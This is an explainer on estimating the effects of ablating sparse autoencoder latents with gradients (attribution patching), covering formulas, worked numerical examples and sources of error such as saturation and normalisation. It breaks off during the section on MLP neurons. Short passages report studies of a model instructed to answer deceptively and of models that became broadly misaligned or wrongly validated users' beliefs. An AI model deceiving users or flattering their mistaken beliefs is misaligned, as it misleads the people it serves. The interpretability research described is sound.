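# Estimating the effect of ablating sparse autoencoder latents from gradients, and how accurate the estimates are

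## What is ablating a latent, and why is its effect estimated?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a running vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and each layer takes in that vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and any vector they read out of the network an activation vector. The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a plural noun or talk of nursing.

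Once the vector is split into pieces, a researcher can remove one piece, run the rest of the model, and see how the output changes. This is called an ablation, and it is the most direct way to find out whether the output depended on that piece. But it is slow, because every removal needs its own run of the model.

### The decomposition

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector x as

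x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each i indexes one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. Its activation fᵢ is a number that changes from token to token, and its decoder direction vᵢ is a fixed vector of length one. The bias b is the same for every input. The error term ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, defined as x minus the other terms, so the equation always holds. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" where many papers use "feature", because "feature" also refers to the concepts that the model itself may represent, which an SAE may or may not have found.

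An SAE's encoder computes the activations from x, and its decoder adds up the directions. A rule between them sets most activations to exactly zero. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below its latent's learned threshold, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 3 models have between 16,000 and a million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active on a typical token.

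The error term, the part of the activation that the latents don't capture, can contain a large part of what the model computes with. Marks and colleagues put it at 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, a very small model. For Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found 6% unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22.

### The metric and the true effect

To speak of "the effect" of a latent, a researcher has to pick one output number to watch. This is the metric, m. Marks and colleagues use verb agreement as their example. After "The teacher" the model should favour "is" over "are", and after "The teachers" the reverse, so they take

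m = log P(are) − log P(is)

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02 after "The teacher". Then m is about −2.3. Now suppose that with one latent ablated the two probabilities become 0.10 and 0.04, which puts m at about −0.9. The true effect of the ablation is the metric after minus the metric before, here about +1.4. The positive sign means that the latent had been favouring the correct singular verb. (The probabilities are made up.)

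This metric is the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the other common metrics. Anything that raises both verbs' logits equally cancels out, and the difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. One weakness of the logit difference is that an intervention that just damages the model tends to bring the two logits closer together, which looks like an effect on the choice between the words.

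### What changes at the ablated site

Say the researcher ablates latent j by giving it some reference value r in place of fⱼ. Everything else on the right-hand side of the decomposition stays as it was, so the new vector is

x′ = x + (r − fⱼ)vⱼ

Setting r = 0 gives x′ = x − fⱼvⱼ. The other latents at that site keep their activations because the encoder is not rerun. Only the later layers are recomputed, starting from x′.

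The error term also stays fixed. Li and Subramani compute it once on the original input and add it back unchanged, so the model with its SAEs in place gives exactly the original model's outputs until they ablate a latent. If they left the error out, the SAE's poor reconstruction would change the metric before any ablation, and the measured effect would include that change as well as the latent's effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) get the same result by subtracting fⱼvⱼ directly from the residual stream, without rebuilding the vector.

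Since vⱼ has length one, the length of the edit equals the change in the latent's activation. Large edits don't necessarily have large effects, so activations alone aren't enough to rank latents. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first for this kind of question by a statistical screening of activations against outputs hardly changed the probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit was only a quarter of the size. The effect depends on how the later layers respond to the direction, which can't be determined from the activation or its correlation with the answer.

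### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

The choice of reference value r determines what the ablation tests. Zero ablation sets the latent to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Counterfactual ablation sets it to the value it takes on a contrasting prompt, such as "The teachers" when the original prompt is "The teacher".

This example uses three imaginary latents, one active on singular nouns, one on plural nouns and one on all nouns, and a dataset in which half the subjects are singular. The last three columns show how much each ablation changes the latent's activation at the noun.

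| Latent | Activation on "The teacher" | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Any noun | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural noun | 0 | 0 | +2 | +4 |

Zero ablation picks up the "any noun" latent, which the model may well need to predict a verb. The counterfactual version misses that latent because both prompts activate it equally. It finds only the latents that carry the difference between singular and plural, including the plural latent, which zero ablation cannot change because it is already off. The effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset. Here every subject is a noun, so the "any noun" latent never varies and mean-ablating it does nothing. Its average over general web text would be much lower, so replacing its activation with that average would be a large edit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes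 mean ablation as deleting the information that varies across a distribution and keeping the information that is constant.

The usual complaint about zero ablation is that zero has no special meaning for an attention head or a neuron, and that setting one to zero can push the network into states it never normally reaches, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes. This is less of a problem for latents, because most of them are already zero on most tokens, but removing a latent that always fires in a given context still leaves an unfamiliar vector. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend contrasting prompts in most situations, both to avoid such unfamiliar states and to isolate one property at a time. Contrasting prompts are not always available, however. Marks and colleagues use them for verb agreement, zero ablation for ordinary running text, and mean ablation when they test a whole circuit.

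*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another variant, resample ablation, which takes the replacement activation from an independently drawn input and averages the measured effects over many draws. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and measures a single effect. The two methods agree if the metric is linear in the activation and can differ if it is not.

It is not entirely clear how much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters in practice. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments under both and compared the drops in task accuracy. Across pairs of tasks, the drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the feed-forward parts of each layer), and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of single neurons. But these sets are large and task accuracy is a coarse measure, so the two ablations might still rank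 individual latents differently. The table shows how they can disagree completely.

### Activation patching

Counterfactual ablation of a latent is one case of activation patching, a technique that works on any part of a network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with its saved value, and checks how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. The researcher then repeats the process for the next activation.

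A latent's measured effect depends on which prompt supplies the replacement value. Suppose either of two latents is enough to produce the right answer. Overwriting one of them in the right-answer run with its value from the wrong-answer prompt changes nothing, because the other is still enough, so each appears to have no effect when tested alone. Copying either latent's right-answer value into the wrong-answer run shows that each is sufficient. If the answer needs both latents, overwriting either one in the right-answer run has a visible effect, but restoring only one in the wrong-answer run does not.

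Networks also compensate for ablations. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, later heads that normally contribute little take over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the later heads compensated for about 70% of what was lost. The "true effect" is therefore only the exact result of one particular intervention, and a latent with a small true effect may still be doing a lot in the undisturbed model. This limitation applies even to an estimate that matches the rerun perfectly.

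### The cost of measuring every latent

Zero-ablating an inactive latent leaves the vector as it was, so one ordinary run of the model already shows which latents can be skipped. That removes almost all of them. What remains is still far too many. With 60 active latents per token, a prompt of 100 tokens and one SAE at each of 26 layers (the depth of Gemma-2-2B), the count is

60 × 100 × 26 = 156,000

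reruns for a single prompt, if each latent at each token gets its own ablation. At 20 milliseconds per run that is 52 minutes, and a dataset of 1,000 prompts would take 36 days.

Sixty active latents per token is a moderate figure. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* labels 30 to 60 as "medium" and 60 to 150 as "large", and the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M's attention outputs average between 127 and 215. McDougall and colleagues place SAEs at three sites in every layer rather than one, which would triple the total.

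Mean ablation requires even more runs because it also changes inactive latents, so hardly any can be skipped. Counterfactual ablation needs a run for each latent whose activation differs between the two prompts. Li and Subramani counted about 10,700 to 31,100 of these per example, out of 425,984 latents in Gemma-2-2B, after merging each latent's occurrences across tokens. With 1,000 examples per task, that is about 11 to 31 million runs per task.

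Several shortcuts make it faster to ablate every latent. A rerun can start at the ablated layer, a GPU can process many reruns at once, and a researcher can first ablate each latent at all tokens together, then test individual tokens only for the latents that matter. These shortcuts help a good deal on a small model with a few prompts, but the computation still grows with the number of latents.

Using a gradient avoids this problem. The gradient of the metric tells us how quickly the metric would change if we changed each activation in the network by a tiny amount. One backward pass, which computes from the output back towards the input, gives these rates for all activations. Attribution patching then estimates the effect of changing an activation by multiplying its rate by the size of the intended change.

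In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates the effects of patching activations using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many activations are of interest. Separately patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda puts the speedup at 30,000 times.

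### What researchers do with the estimates

The most cautious way to use the estimates is to rank all the latents by estimated effect and then actually ablate the top few. Nanda recommends this approach, and points out that in such a search a missed latent is a worse mistake than a false alarm. The ablations will expose any false alarms, but they won't be run on latents that the ranking missed.

Tiwari and colleagues used a version of this approach on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false. They ranked 16,384 latents by the size of the gradient alone, and separately by how strongly a linear classifier of truthfulness weighted each one. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 1% for 16 random latents.

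Other researchers use the estimates to choose what goes into a circuit, a map of the latents and error terms behind some behaviour and the connections between them. Marks and colleagues keep every latent whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. They did this for a classifier that was supposed to tell professors from nurses but had learned to rely on gender, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Sixty-seven latents passed the threshold. The researchers inspected them and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5%. They inspected only those 67, so a gender latent whose effect was badly underestimated would have stayed in the classifier.

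## How does one gradient estimate the effect of every latent?

Attribution patching replaces the reruns with a linear approximation. If the prompt and everything else at the ablated site stay fixed, the metric depends only on the latent's activation. The true effect of an ablation is the metric's value at the reference activation r minus its value at the original activation fⱼ. Computing the value at r exactly takes a rerun, so attribution patching approximates it by following the tangent line from fⱼ to r. The slope of that line comes from a backward pass through the original run.

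### From a tangent to a formula

In symbols, this is a Taylor expansion of the metric around the original activation:

m(r) = m(fⱼ) + (∂m/∂fⱼ)(r − fⱼ) + terms in (r − fⱼ)² and higher powers

Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the higher ones, so

estimated effect = (∂m/∂fⱼ)(r − fⱼ)

The dropped terms are the error, and they depend on how much the slope changes between fⱼ and r.

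This still seems to need a separate derivative for every latent, but the decomposition x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε makes the derivatives almost free. Raising fⱼ by a tiny amount moves x by that amount along vⱼ, and the metric depends on fⱼ only through x. By the chain rule,

∂m/∂fⱼ = ∇ₓm · vⱼ

Here ∇ₓm is the gradient of the metric at the site, a vector with one slope for each coordinate of x. It is the same for every latent at that site and token, and only the decoder direction differs between latents. One backward pass computes it at every layer and token.

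Suppose x has only three coordinates and ∇ₓm is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). Latent A has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an activation of 5. The dot product is

0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

so each unit of activation adds about 0.44 to the metric. Zero ablation changes the activation by −5, and the estimated effect is 0.44 × (−5) = −2.2. If a contrasting prompt gave latent A an activation of 3, the estimate for counterfactual ablation would be 0.44 × (−2) = −0.88, from the same gradient.

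The example also includes a latent B with direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 2. The error term is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the bias is zero.

| Part of x | Vector | Estimated effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | (3, 0, 4) | −2.2 |
| Latent B | (0, 2, 0) | +0.2 |
| Error term | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.35 |
| All of x | (3.5, 1.5, 4.5) | −2.35 |

The estimates for the parts add up to the estimate for the whole. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026) contains the same algebra for image models. The latents' scores sum to the gradient dotted with the SAE's reconstruction (leaving out the bias), and the rest belongs to the error term. Nanda likes this property because researchers can split any component into pieces and score them separately. The scores add up only within a layer, though. If a latent at layer 7 influences the output through a latent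 at layer 8, both scores include that influence, and adding them counts it twice.

True effects need not add up even within a layer, since one latent can make another redundant.

### Which run supplies the gradient

When an experiment contrasts two prompts, the gradient has to come from the run that the researcher edits. Nanda copies activations from a "clean" prompt into the run on a "corrupted" one, so he takes the gradient from the corrupted run. Marks and colleagues edit the clean run and take the gradient there. Swapping the direction reverses the sign of the change in activation, but the gradient also comes from a different point, so the two estimates can differ in size as well as sign. Both are valid, because they estimate the effects of different interventions.

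Zero ablation doesn't need a contrasting prompt, so one forward and one backward pass are enough.

### Keeping track of gradients when SAEs are attached

Marks and colleagues treat the latents and error terms as part of the model's own computation. Their procedure for scoring nodes is roughly this:

1. Run the model on the prompt. At each site, compute the latents' activations and the error term, then give the next layer the sum Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε in place of x. The numbers stay the same, but the software that computes gradients now has the activations as variables.
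2. If there is a contrasting prompt, run the model on that too and save the replacement values.
3. Compute the metric on the first prompt and do one backward pass, which yields a gradient for every latent and every error term at every token.
4. Multiply each latent's gradient by the change in its activation. The error term is a vector, so take the dot product of its gradient with its change.
5. Combine the scores over tokens and prompts, and keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold.

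The natural way to compute the error term is to subtract the reconstruction x̂ from x, which makes the site's output x̂ + (x − x̂). Any change to x̂ then cancels, so every latent gets a gradient of exactly zero. For example, if latent A's activation rises by one, the reconstruction moves by v_A, the error term moves by −v_A, and the output does not change. Marks and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient on the error term, which treats it as a constant during the backward pass. The gradient then describes the intended ablation, which also holds the error term fixed.

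But the stop-gradient spoils the gradients for earlier layers. In the original model, a change to x at this site simply carries on to the next layer. With the error term frozen, the gradient can get back past the site only through the SAE's decoder and encoder, and it loses whatever the latents fail to capture. Suppose that in the example above each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is then

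0.44 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) − 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.264, −0.1, 0.352)

when it should be (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). Take an earlier latent whose contribution arrives at this site along (0.8, 0, −0.6), at right angles to both A and B. Its slope should be −0.08, and it comes out as zero. With an SAE at every layer, the gradient suffers a loss like this at each one on its way back.

Marks and colleagues fix this with a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the site's output straight to its input during the backward pass, as if the SAE were not there. With both fixes, the gradient is exact for the latents at every layer.

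Marks and colleagues mention a simpler way to get the same node scores but do not use it. A researcher can run the unmodified model, save ∇ₓm at each site, and then take its dot product with each decoder direction. This method needs neither fix. Having the latents inside the computation is more useful when the researcher also wants the derivative of one latent with respect to another, as for the edges of a circuit.

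### Combining tokens and prompts

A latent can be active at many tokens, and a single prompt gives only noisy evidence about it, so Marks and colleagues combine its scores in a way that depends on the data. In sentences built from a template, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the third word always plays the same role, so they treat the latent at each token position as a separate node and average each node's score over prompts. In ordinary text, positions don't correspond across prompts, so they sum the latent's scores over all tokens in each prompt and then average the sums over prompts. Each sum estimates the effect of ablating the latent at every token at once, since first-order effects add.

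The averaging needs to come after the multiplication. Suppose a latent is active on one of four prompts, with an activation of 4 and a slope of −0.5. On the other three prompts, its activation is zero and the slope is +0.3. The estimated effect of zero ablation is +2 on the first prompt and zero on the others, which averages to +0.5. Averaging the activations (1.0) and the slopes (0.1) separately before multiplying would give −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

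Guo and colleagues split the average score for zero ablation into two parts, one from the average activation and average slope, and one from the covariance between activation and slope. They point out that the covariance can be the larger part when a latent fires rarely. In their experiments, it was larger for a substantial share of the latents they had selected, so each prompt needs its own backward pass.

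Averaging can also hide latents. In the published version of their paper, Marks and colleagues average the signed scores, then compare the absolute value of the average with the threshold. A latent that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half would be left out of the circuit, even if it had a strong effect on each prompt.

### Why the encoder's rule adds no error

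SAE encoders have corners and jumps. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has a corner at zero. A JumpReLU activation drops directly from its threshold to zero, and a TopK SAE can swap one latent for another after a tiny change in their scores. A tangent line approximates a function poorly across a jump, so it would be reasonable to worry about gradient estimates for zero ablation, which takes a latent from above its threshold to zero.

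The encoder's activation rule doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimate, because the ablation only subtracts fⱼvⱼ from x and doesn't rerun the encoder. If the activation were lowered gradually from 5 to 0, x would move along a straight line, even while the activation passed through values below the threshold, which the encoder would never produce. With a TopK SAE, removing one latent doesn't cause the next-largest latent to become active.

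Guo and colleagues make the same point formally. The encoder, even one with a JumpReLU threshold, determines the size of the edit but does not affect the gradient of the downstream model. In the four models they study, the layers after the SAE consist of normalisation, attention and smooth activation functions, all of which have well-defined gradients. Any error in the estimate therefore comes from curvature in those layers. This is no longer true if a later SAE has to encode the edited vector, as when researchers estimate the connections between latents.

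### From attention heads to latents

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic, with Chris Olah and other colleagues, for ordinary parts of a network such as attention heads, neurons and layer outputs. The post tests it on GPT-2 Small with prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The metric is the difference between the two names' logits. The estimates agreed well with activation patching for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, and were enough to recover the outline of a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. They were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP block.

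Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the entire residual stream is a large change. A single latent is normally a small part of the residual stream, which suggests the method will do better on latents, though some latents are large.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method from components to the connections between them and found that it outperformed existing automated ways of finding circuits.

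In 2024, Marks and colleagues and Anthropic each extended the method to SAE latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an experiment on an 18-layer model with an SAE on the residual stream at layer 9. The researchers gave the model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and scored every latent at the token "Jordan", using the logit of "basketball" minus that of "golf" as the metric. Each score was the latent's activation times the dot product of its direction with the metric's gradient. This is the zero-ablation estimate with the sign reversed, so a positive score means that the latent supports "basketball" over "golf".

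One latent, which fires on words such as "layup" and "point guard", stood out clearly. The same procedure found a baseball latent for Babe Ruth and a tennis latent for Serena Williams.

For Jordan and Ruth, but not for Williams, it also gave high scores to latents that fire on the ends of names. The researchers guessed that the model links tennis to "Serena" alone but needs the full names of the other two. To test this, they replaced the surnames of a few athletes with "Smith". The model kept its original answer in exactly the cases where a name-ending latent had scored low. This supports the scores, but the test changed prompts rather than ablating latents, and the researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Later that year, Anthropic (2024) applied the same kind of score to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model.

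### GradSAE

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, propose GradSAE, which scores the latents of an existing SAE rather than training a new one. The metric is the model's logits for the answer it generated. For each latent and token, the score is the activation times the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. They define influence as the output with the latent minus the output without it, so a positive score again means that the latent supports the answer. They average the scores over the prompt's tokens and keep only the latents with positive averages.

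Unlike the procedure above, GradSAE passes the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer without adding the error term. Its scores therefore apply to the model with the SAE inserted, which may behave differently from the original model.

The proof in the paper's appendix also has a gap. It expands the output around the ablated activation, which would require the slope there, and so another run for each latent, but the method uses the slope at the original activation. The two estimates agree only if the slope hardly changes between those activations, which is the assumption behind the whole approximation.

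Shu and colleagues checked their ranking by ablation, using Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a layer 9 SAE with 131,000 latents, and questions the model could answer correctly about short passages. They set the top-scoring latents to zero at every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly. For comparison, they did the same with the latents that had the highest average activation.

| Latents set to zero | Exact matches, ranked by activation | Exact matches, ranked by GradSAE |
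|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half of the active latents (about 51) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The gap was wider in later layers. Ablating half of the active latents at layer 20 left 73.8% of answers correct when the latents were chosen by activation and 9.1% when they were chosen by GradSAE. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ablating only the top latent reduced accuracy to 88.6% with the activation ranking and 65.7% with GradSAE. On average, only 18% of the latents in the top half by activation were also in GradSAE's top half.

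This is good evidence that the gradient adds useful information to the activation. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because Shu and colleagues didn't compare each latent's score with its own true effect. They ablated latents in groups, except in the single-latent test, and measured whether the answer changed. When they ablated the lowest-scoring latents, accuracy stayed at about 98% or higher, but the same happened when they ablated the latents with the lowest activations. Most latents don't matter much to the answer, so a mediocre ranking can do as well on this test as a good one.

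### Latent attribution for misaligned completions

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses gradients to find out why a model sometimes behaves badly. An earlier method by the same researchers at OpenAI compared a model before and after a problematic round of training, then tested the latents whose activations had changed most. That method needed two closely related models, and a latent may not cause the bad behaviour even if its activation changes a lot. The newer method scores the latents of a single model.

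They start from a prompt to which the model sometimes gives a good completion and sometimes a bad one. The metric L is the model's loss on a completion, which is lower when the completion is more probable. For each latent i and each token t of the prompt, they compute

δ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

where a is the activation vector at token t, ā is its average over a large set of prompts, g is the gradient of L at a, and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. This is the estimate for a mean ablation: the slope g · dᵢ times the change from a · dᵢ to ā · dᵢ. A positive score means that removing the direction would make the completion less probable. They average δ over the prompt's tokens, subtract the average for the good completion from the average for the bad one, and then average the difference over many such pairs.

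The formula uses the projection a · dᵢ instead of the latent's activation, so it leaves out the encoder. The projection measures everything in the activation vector that lies along the decoder direction. In the three-coordinate example, latent A has an activation of 5, but the projection of x onto its direction is 5.7 because the error term also points partly that way. Even a latent that the encoder has set to zero can have a sizeable projection and so a sizeable score. The results are therefore more about decoder directions than about latents as the SAE computes them.

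Dupre la Tour and Mossing scored latents in two experiments and took the top 100 in each. In one, they used 35 pairs of completions to study a model that had become misaligned much more broadly after training on inaccurate health information. In the other, they used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. They checked the selected latents by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction while the model writes, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both experiments, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger.

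The same latent came first in both. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model's writing provocative and aggressive. It also induced each behaviour more strongly than any other latent, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Steering is a different intervention from the mean ablation whose effect δ estimates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish the gradient alone, which finds latents that could push the model towards a completion, from attribution, which finds latents that were active and did push it. Steering a separate, well-behaved model towards misalignment tests what a latent could do. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned model is closer to an ablation, but the grader judges newly sampled completions, whereas δ concerns the probability of a particular existing one. They do not report running the mean ablation,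 and they note that the approximation is poor where the gradient changes a lot between the original projection and the average. Their results show that the scores are useful for choosing latents to steer with, but not how close any individual score is to the true change in loss.

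## Why does the estimate differ from the true effect?

The estimate goes wrong to the extent that the metric's slope changes between the latent's original activation and its replacement.

### A formula for the error

Let δ be the edit, the vector that the ablation adds to the activation vector. For a latent, δ = (r − fⱼ)vⱼ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

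true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives at the original activation vector, and δᵀHδ measures how strongly the metric curves in the direction of the edit. The remainder Φ(δ) collects the third and higher powers. For a single latent, the curvature term is

½ (r − fⱼ)² vⱼᵀHvⱼ

The factor vⱼᵀHvⱼ depends on the prompt and the latent's direction but not on how much the activation changes. Doubling the change in activation therefore doubles the estimate and quadruples the second-order part of the error. Under zero ablation the change is the whole activation, so the estimates are most likely to be inaccurate for the latents with the largest activations.

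Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing "John gave the bag to" with "Mary". One attention head in layer 4, which detects repeated names, has a true effect of 0.765 and an estimated effect of 0.174. It ranks 7th of 144 heads by true effect and 27th by estimate. They attribute the gap to the head's large activation and say that attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of such heads, though this is the only example they work through.

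The remainder grows at most with the cube of the edit's length, provided there is a limit to how fast the curvature can change. Zhang and Wang estimated that limit for attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, its median fell from 0.065 at the first layer to 0.0001 at the last, which makes sense because a late edit passes through fewer layers. They found no such trend in Gemma-2-2B, so we can't assume that estimates are always better for late layers.

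### A worked example

Suppose the metric is s(f − 2), where f is a latent's activation and s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The logistic function rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that is steepest at z = 0, and its slope is s(1 − s). Zero ablation sets f to 0, so the metric becomes s(−2) ≈ 0.119 whatever the original activation was.

| Activation f | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
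| 1 | −0.150 | −0.197 |
| 2 | −0.381 | −0.500 |
| 3 | −0.612 | −0.590 |
| 4 | −0.762 | −0.420 |
| 6 | −0.863 | −0.106 |
| 8 | −0.878 | −0.020 |

At f = 6 the metric is 0.982 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.018. The estimate is small because it uses only this local slope. This flattening, called saturation, causes underestimates because the actual ablation lowers the activation past the flat part of the curve, where the metric falls faster.

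The curve is steepest at f = 2. The tangent line there falls from 0.5 to 0, but the curve flattens on the way down and only reaches 0.119, so starting where the curve is steep causes an overestimate.

In this example, the estimate is at most about a third too large, but the underestimates have no such limit. At f = 8, the estimate is too small by a factor of 44. The estimates also rank some latents in the wrong order. A latent with an activation of 1 gets a larger estimate than one with an activation of 6, even though the second latent's true effect is almost six times as large.

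The curvature at the starting point explains only part of the estimate's error. At f = 6, the second-order term ½δᵀHδ is −0.307, while the total error is −0.757. At f = 2, the term is zero because the logistic curve has its inflection point there, but the estimate is still off by 0.119. For large edits, the higher-order terms can contribute more to the error than the second-order term.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on which end of the change the gradient is taken at. Raising the activation from 0 to 6 has a true effect of +0.863, the same size as the effect of lowering it from 6 to 0. The slope at 0 is 0.105, so the estimate is +0.630, or 73% of the true effect. When the activation was lowered from 6 to 0, the estimate used the slope at 6 and was 12% of the true effect.

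### Attention weights

Real models contain this same curve. An attention head scores each token it can attend to by taking the dot product of the current token's query vector and that token's key vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If only one key changes, that token's weight is a logistic function of its score. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.982 and a latent contributes 6 units of its score. Removing the latent lowers the weight by 0.863, to 0.119, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.106.

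Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for such cases in the model Pythia-12B. They gave it a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country, then replaced activations with those from a similar prompt about Beijing. They ranked components by estimated effect and by true effect, and found many false negatives, meaning components with a large true effect but a small estimate. Queries and keys were especially common among these, and in many cases the replacement changed an attention weight a lot. This pattern would be expected if saturation were the cause, and recomputing the softmax exactly, a repair described in a later section, removed most of the false negatives in this test.

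Later layers compute their queries and keys from vectors that include the latent's contribution, so estimates of the latent's effect through attention weights can have the same problem.

The direction of patching also seems to matter. On the task with John and Mary, Kramár and colleagues got noticeably worse estimates when they copied activations from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run than when they did the reverse. They have no satisfactory explanation for this.

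A tiny gradient in an attention head doesn't always mean that the estimate is wrong. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output z with respect to the score aⱼ of token j:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The sum runs over the other tokens k. Each s is an attention weight, and each g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Attention is saturated when token j has nearly all the weight. Every other sₖ is then close to zero, and so is the gradient.

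The gradient is also zero if all the tokens that share the attention have the same g. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and both carry the value 1. Removing either score shifts its weight to the other token and leaves the output at 1, so the estimate agrees with the true effect of a single ablation. Edin and colleagues call this "attention self-repair" and still treat it as a failure of gradient methods, because removing both scores would change the output.

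### Normalisation

Before most of its computations, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Take a latent with activation f whose direction is at right angles to the rest of the vector, and let the rest have length 2. If a later layer reads the rescaled vector along the latent's direction, it gets

f / √(f² + 4)

At f = 6 the normalized value is 0.949, and zero ablation reduces it to 0, so the true effect is −0.949. The estimate is −0.095. The slope is so small because increasing the activation also makes the whole vector longer, and dividing by that length cancels most of the increase.

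For this function, the estimate always equals the true effect times 4/(f² + 4), which is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from everything other than the latent. At f = 6, that share is 10%, so the estimate is a tenth of the true effect. For a latent that contributes only 1% of the squared length, the estimate would be within 1% of the true effect. Normalisation therefore causes serious error only for latents that make up a large part of the vector.

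Removing such a latent also amplifies everything else in the vector. In the example, a layer that reads along the rest of the vector gets 0.316 before the ablation and 1 after it, a change of +0.684, while the gradient predicts +0.285. Edin and colleagues regard this amplification as another interaction that hides how important a component is. Under the definition used here, it is part of the true effect, and the gradient misestimates its size.

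Nanda points out an extreme case after the last layer, where the model only normalises the residual stream and converts it to logits. Normalisation cancels the effect of stretching the whole vector, so its gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. The estimated effect of setting the entire residual stream to zero there is therefore exactly zero, although doing so would wipe out everything the model had computed. Since the estimates for the parts add up to the estimate for the whole, the zero-ablation estimates for the latents, the bias and the error term must also sum to zero at that point.

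This surprised Nanda, who had expected patches to the residual stream near the final layer to work almost perfectly, because so little computation remains. The estimate goes wrong in a similar way when the stream is replaced with one from another prompt. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only normalises its input. If the replacement vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, the tangent approximation gives a vector that points halfway between the two and is 1.41 times the correct length.

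### MLP neurons and products

An MLP neuron applies an activation function to its input, usually a smooth function that is nearly flat for negative inputs and nearly straight for positive ones. ReLU is the simplest function of this shape.

Suppose a latent with activation f excites a ReLU neuron whose input is f − 2. At f = 6, the neuron's output is 4 and its slope with respect to f is 1. The gradient estimate for setting f to zero is therefore a change of −6, but the true change is −4 because the neuron's output can't go below zero.

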